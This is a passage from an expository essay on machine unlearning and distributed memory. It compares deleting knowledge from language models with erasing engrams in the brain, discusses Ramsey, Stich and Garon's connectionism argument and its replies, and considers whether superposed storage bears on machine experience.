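An engineer can therefore find every row that a phrase uses, but many phrases share each row, so deleting it could also affect the others. The model's compressed vocabulary has nearly 100,000 tokens, so there are almost ten billion possible pairs. In a table with ten million rows, each row would serve about a thousand of those pairs, although most pairs never occur in real text. Using several hash functions makes it unlikely that two phrases share all their rows, but it also spreads each phrase over several shared rows, which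 is superposed storage on a smaller scale.

The facts may also be stored outside the tables, because training adjusts the other weights at the same time and those weights can learn the same facts. If the rows for "Eiffel Tower" were erased, the model might still recognise the tower from a description such as "the iron tower in Paris".

Knowledge is easier to delete when it is kept in documents that the model reads as needed. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use filtered-out information when it was included in their prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use this weakness by training a model without hazardous biology, keeping the missing documents in a database, and giving only trusted users access to it. The company could then delete a document without changing the model's weights.

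Even so, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, warn that systems built around language models may keep copies of information in caches, summaries and records of earlier conversations, so deleting the original record doesn't show that its influence is gone. The theory of complementary learning systems describes a similar problem in the brain, where removing a memory from the hippocampus doesn't erase it once the cortex has learned it.

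### What access to the weights changes

Nobody can choose everything an animal experiences, start again with a blank copy of the animal, or decide which synapses each experience may change. Josselyn's laboratory probably came closest when it used a protein to influence which neurons would store a fear memory and later killed those neurons.

An engineer can read all of a model's weights without disturbing them, whereas electron microscopes can map synapses only in dead tissue. This access makes precise edits possible, but it is just as useful to anyone trying to recover the removed knowledge. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune all of them on chosen text, thousands of times if needed. Researchers trying to revive a mouse's memory usually have to work through its senses or through cells that were labelled in advance.

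Copying also makes knowledge both easier and harder to remove from a model than from a brain. An engineer can try a hundred edits on copies of a model and discard the failures, while a neuroscientist who kills the wrong cells can't bring them back. But killing the right cells may destroy the only copy of a memory, whereas once a developer has published a model's weights, deleting something from the developer's own copy doesn't change the copies other people have.

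Engineers can compare a model with a twin retrained without the unwanted knowledge, which gives them both a target and a strict test. The English-only model showed that a network could give ideal answers and still retain hidden knowledge of Korean. Researchers have no such twin for a mouse that stops freezing at a tone, because no other mouse has lived the same life without the shock. Some of the apparent difference between brains and models may therefore come from the tests. A treatment that seems to erase a mouse's memory might look like suppression if researchers could examine the mouse as thoroughly as a model.

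Synapses keep changing even without deliberate training, which can make a memory easier or harder to remove. If a memory needs constant upkeep, a drug that interrupts the upkeep may destroy it. But the brain may move a memory to other synapses or rebuild lost connections. A model's weights don't change between training runs, so an unused fact can last indefinitely, and a clean deletion should last too. Developers often keep training their models, however, and Xu and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after each update in case the removed material has returned.

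## Whether a distributed store contains separate memories at all

Anyone who asks for a memory to be deleted assumes that it is stored as a separate item. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some networks contain no such items. On their view, if a network stores many propositions in the same weights, no part of it is the belief that dogs have fur, so there is no separate belief that could cause an action or be removed.

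### Sixteen propositions in one small network

Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate items. A man can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs also seem to act separately. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed, and that the train he claims to have caught is not running. Either belief would be enough to conclude that the butler is lying, but we assume there is a fact about which of them led Clouseau to that conclusion. Ramsey and colleagues call this view propositional modularity. It holds that beliefs have meanings, cause other beliefs and actions, and are functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain, lose or use one without the others.

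Many older computer models of memory fit this view. Some gave each proposition its own labelled node, so a programmer could erase one without changing the rest.

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, called Network A, on 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true and six false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition was a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network had 68 connection weights and five biases, which are numbers added to a unit's total input.

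The network uses many of these numbers to produce each answer, and each number helps encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it "simply makes no sense to ask" whether one stored proposition helped produce a particular answer.

They then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable group of differences corresponded to the new proposition. Different random starting weights could produce such differences on their own, which weakens the comparison. Countless networks with different weights could store the information that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues saw no feature that all those sets of weights would share. If there is none, psychology could have no laws about everyone who believes that dogs have fur.

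They concluded that if networks like these turn out to be the best account of human memory, beliefs do not exist any more than caloric does, the fluid that physicists once thought was heat. They took no position on whether the brain works this way.

### Spread out but still separable

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, grants that such a network has no discrete part for each proposition, but argues that a proposition stored across many weights can still have effects. Egan compares it to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one thing with its own effect on the body, whether or not the structure that makes it up appears in the laws of biochemistry. The example is not ideal, since the mutation is a single changed letter of DNA rather than something distributed, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. Egan also cites a simple network by Forster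 and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is distributed.

The Hebbian associator supports Egan. Each of its answers is a sum with a known contribution from every stored item, so it makes sense to ask whether one item contributed, and subtraction can remove that contribution. Ramsey and colleagues were discussing networks with hidden units, where no such simple sum is available. The associator doesn't refute their argument about those networks, but it shows that memories can share every weight and still be separate in that each can be removed on its own.

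The philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1991 analysis, described in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, separates representations that merely extend over many units from those that are superposed, meaning that different items use the same resources. His thesis, *Distributed Representation*, treats superposition as the essence of distribution, with a single point in the space of representations standing for many contents at once. He recognised that superposition comes in degrees, since two items may share only some of their resources. Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, makes a similar distinction. He argues that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored items comes from superposition rather than distribution, and that such explanations remain possible even with superposition.

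Ramsey and colleagues admitted that their networks might be separable in some way nobody had noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, making the sentence hard for an observer to locate, yet someone who understood the system could erase it cleanly. They accepted that finding such a hidden code in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one.

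Anthropic (2023), in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, says that understanding neural networks requires splitting their representations into independent components. There is some evidence of separability in small networks. LibreTexts describes an experiment in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem and removed its 16 hidden units one at a time. The more local a unit's function was, the more severe and specific the damage. Researchers therefore have to measure how separable each network's contents are, because the learning method alone does not determine it.

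### Activity and causal role

Another reply is that a network's beliefs may lie in its activity instead of its weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins suggested that this pattern could be the network's separate encoding of the proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answered that patterns of activity don't last as beliefs do. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they may not have thought about it until now. A network also has only one pattern of activity at a time.

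Patterns of activity may still provide the shared feature that Ramsey and colleagues could not find in the weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laakso and Cottrell found that networks with different structures develop very similar patterns of activity when trained on the same task. Nicholas Shea proposes that content belongs to clusters of such patterns, which researchers can compare between networks. Smolensky had already suggested in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that individual variables in a network stand for features finer than everyday concepts. If so, nobody should expect to find "dog" or "fur" in a single unit, and a belief about dogs would have to be a higher-level pattern.

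Erasing a pattern of activity does not remove the knowledge, though, because the weights that produced the pattern remain and will produce it again at the next question.

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested a more durable candidate, the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern when given a certain proposition. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions last but are not separate. The same weights support all of them, so nobody could say that Clouseau's disposition about the train was active while the one about the hotel was inactive.

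The philosopher Andy Clark thought one could say that a particular belief caused an action without finding a separate part that stores it. He proposed that a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help would not have phoned without believing there had been a crash, but would have phoned without believing that cats have fur. Stich objected in *Do True Believers Exist?* that this test fails when either of two beliefs would have been enough. Even if the belief about the train led Clouseau to his conclusion, without it he might still have reached the same conclusion from his belief about the hotel.

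The same thing happens in the two-item network trained by the delta rule. When item 2's cue arrives, the network's output is 1, and the part of the weights that came from item 1 supplies 0.375 of it. A network trained without item 1 also outputs 1, because item 2's part is then larger and supplies the whole output. By Clark's test, then, item 1 made no difference to the output it helped produce.

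Clark gives a more radical reply in *Dealing in Futures*. He argues that ascribing a belief describes the skills and responses of a whole organism, and that the facts that make the ascription true need not be about any particular inner part. This protects belief from Ramsey and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't help someone who wants to remove a belief, since a skill of the whole system has no obvious part to remove. In *Superpositional connectionism*, Clark also argues that superposed storage matters most during learning and later retraining, and less when a system is solving a problem. The relearning experiments support this, since models that gave the same answers behaved differently once researchers trained them further.

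Stich later doubted the last step of the 1990 argument. Beliefs might exist even if everyday psychology is badly wrong about them, just as the planets existed even though Ptolemy was badly wrong about them. He came to think that no correct theory of reference settles such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false.

### A memory and its carrier

Neuroscientists have a related problem with the word "engram". O'Sullivan (2025), in *Engrams reconsidered*, a thesis from Tomás Ryan's laboratory, finds that they use it in several senses. It can mean the content of a memory (what the memory is about), the carrier or "vehicle" (the physical change that preserves this content), or just the group of cells that researchers have labelled.

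Identifying the carrier of a memory does not reveal its content. O'Sullivan points out that two genes of the same length may look almost identical physically, though one codes for a plant enzyme and the other for a protein on the surface of a virus. The carrier might work as an index for rebuilding a memory, or only make some patterns of brain activity more likely than others, without containing a compressed copy of the experience.

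Experiments that kill or silence labelled cells act on the carriers of memory, as do methods such as *AI Engram* that subtract weights. *A Structural View of AI Engrams*, by jeakwon, also identifies the engram with a carrier, defining it as the change that learning makes to a model's weights. In a superposed store, one carrier holds many contents, so destroying it can remove too much. The same content can also have different carriers, since two models can hold it in quite different weights. Destroying one carrier can therefore remove too little if the system holds the content elsewhere or can work it out.

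Philosophers have also argued about whether remembering requires a separate trace of each event. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher held in 1966 that people remember an event only if experiencing it left a trace, similar in structure to the experience, that helps to produce what they later say. In one of their cases, a man describes an accident to a friend, and then a blow to the head makes him forget it. The friend repeats the details, and the man later recounts them after forgetting who told him. His account is accurate and derives from what he saw, but he is not remembering the accident, because he learned the details from his friend.

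In a 1998 book on the history of memory traces, John Sutton defended traces but not the idea that each is a fixed, separate item. He thought traces were superposed and could blend, so remembering reconstructs the past instead of fetching a record of it. Sarah Robins argued in 2016 that distributed traces cannot play the role Martin and Deutscher's theory gives them, because they provide no way to follow the causal history of an individual memory. Other approaches do not treat traces, or engrams, as central, and O'Sullivan cites Schacter and Addis as an example.

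Robins's objection has some force against the two-item network, whose weights do not record which pair of items it learned. Developers may keep a record of what they trained a model on, but only outside the network. If Robins is right, one could conclude either that remembering needs separate traces or that Martin and Deutscher set too strict a condition for it. Either way, unlearning in the usual sense, like their theory, concerns where an ability came from as well as whether it is present.

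### What "delete this fact" could mean

A request to delete "Fish have eggs" from Network B has a clear meaning even though no part of the network is that belief. A network trained on only the other 16 propositions shows what the result should be, and Ramsey and colleagues had already built one, Network A. Removing a belief requires a difference between having learned it and not having learned it, but the belief doesn't have to be a separate part of the network.

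Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A on a set of propositions that included "Dogs have legs" but nothing about whether cats have legs. When they presented "Cats have legs", the network correctly classified it as true. Simple resemblance to a trained proposition does not explain this, because the string for "Cats have legs" matches those for "Cats have fleas", which is true, and "Cats have fins", which is false, in 14 of 16 digits each. The network was probably using what it had learned about several animals and properties together.

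An engineer could take an instruction to delete this fact in at least three ways:

- **Remove the influence of the training examples that state it.** There are none, so the forget set is empty and the network should go on answering "true".
- **Stop the network from giving the answer.** Training the output towards 0 would do this, but in this network an output near 0 means "false". The network would have gained the belief that cats have no legs, which is not the same as losing the belief that they do.
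- **Make the fact impossible to work out.** This means removing some of what supports it, perhaps that dogs have legs or that cats have paws, and the instruction does not say which.

Separate storage would not remove this ambiguity. Egan notes that even models with a discrete symbol for each stored proposition cannot hold a symbol for everything a person believes. Defenders of these models distinguish core beliefs, which the system stores explicitly, from others that it can derive. A person who had never considered whether cats have legs might believe that they do without having a symbol for that belief to delete. Egan also doubts that people lose beliefs strictly one at a time. Someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also stops believing that nobody can ring.

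### From storage to minds

Brains probably superpose memories too, but this likeness doesn't support the idea that a network has experiences, or that it matters morally how people treat it. A feature is evidence of experience only if it is more likely in things that have experiences than in things that don't, and anyone can produce superposed storage by adding a few lists of numbers. The rose-and-steak network holds two memories in the same sixteen weights, and it only multiplies and adds. LibreTexts quotes van Gelder as saying that his definition covers cases from "the brain, connectionism, psychology, or optics". A holographic plate, which can store several images in the same material, is an optical case.

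Minds may not need distributed storage. Jerry Fodor's language-of-thought theory holds that people think in discrete, sentence-like symbols. People would still have experiences if that theory were true.

Some philosophers are willing to credit machines with beliefs on grounds that don't depend on how the machines store information. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, quotes Daniel Dennett's view that anything is a believer if treating it as one reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour, whatever is inside it. A capable network might pass this test. Clark found the test too generous because it also seems to count a robot that runs on an enormous look-up table, with every answer stored separately. He added that a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving that concept.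 Stich objected that his cat would fail the first condition. Under the second, one would have to show that a system has conscious experiences before crediting it with concepts, and the way it stores its memories does not show this.

The best case for giving the likeness some weight comes from functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of. A functionalist could argue that superposed storage is part of the organisation that gives brains experiences, and that a network sharing enough of that organisation would also have them. This is a serious position, but the associator already has superposed storage, so the evidence would have to come from the rest of the organisation. Moral status is a further question. Many philosophers tie it to the capacity to suffer or to have interests, and how a system stores memories does not show whether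 it has either.
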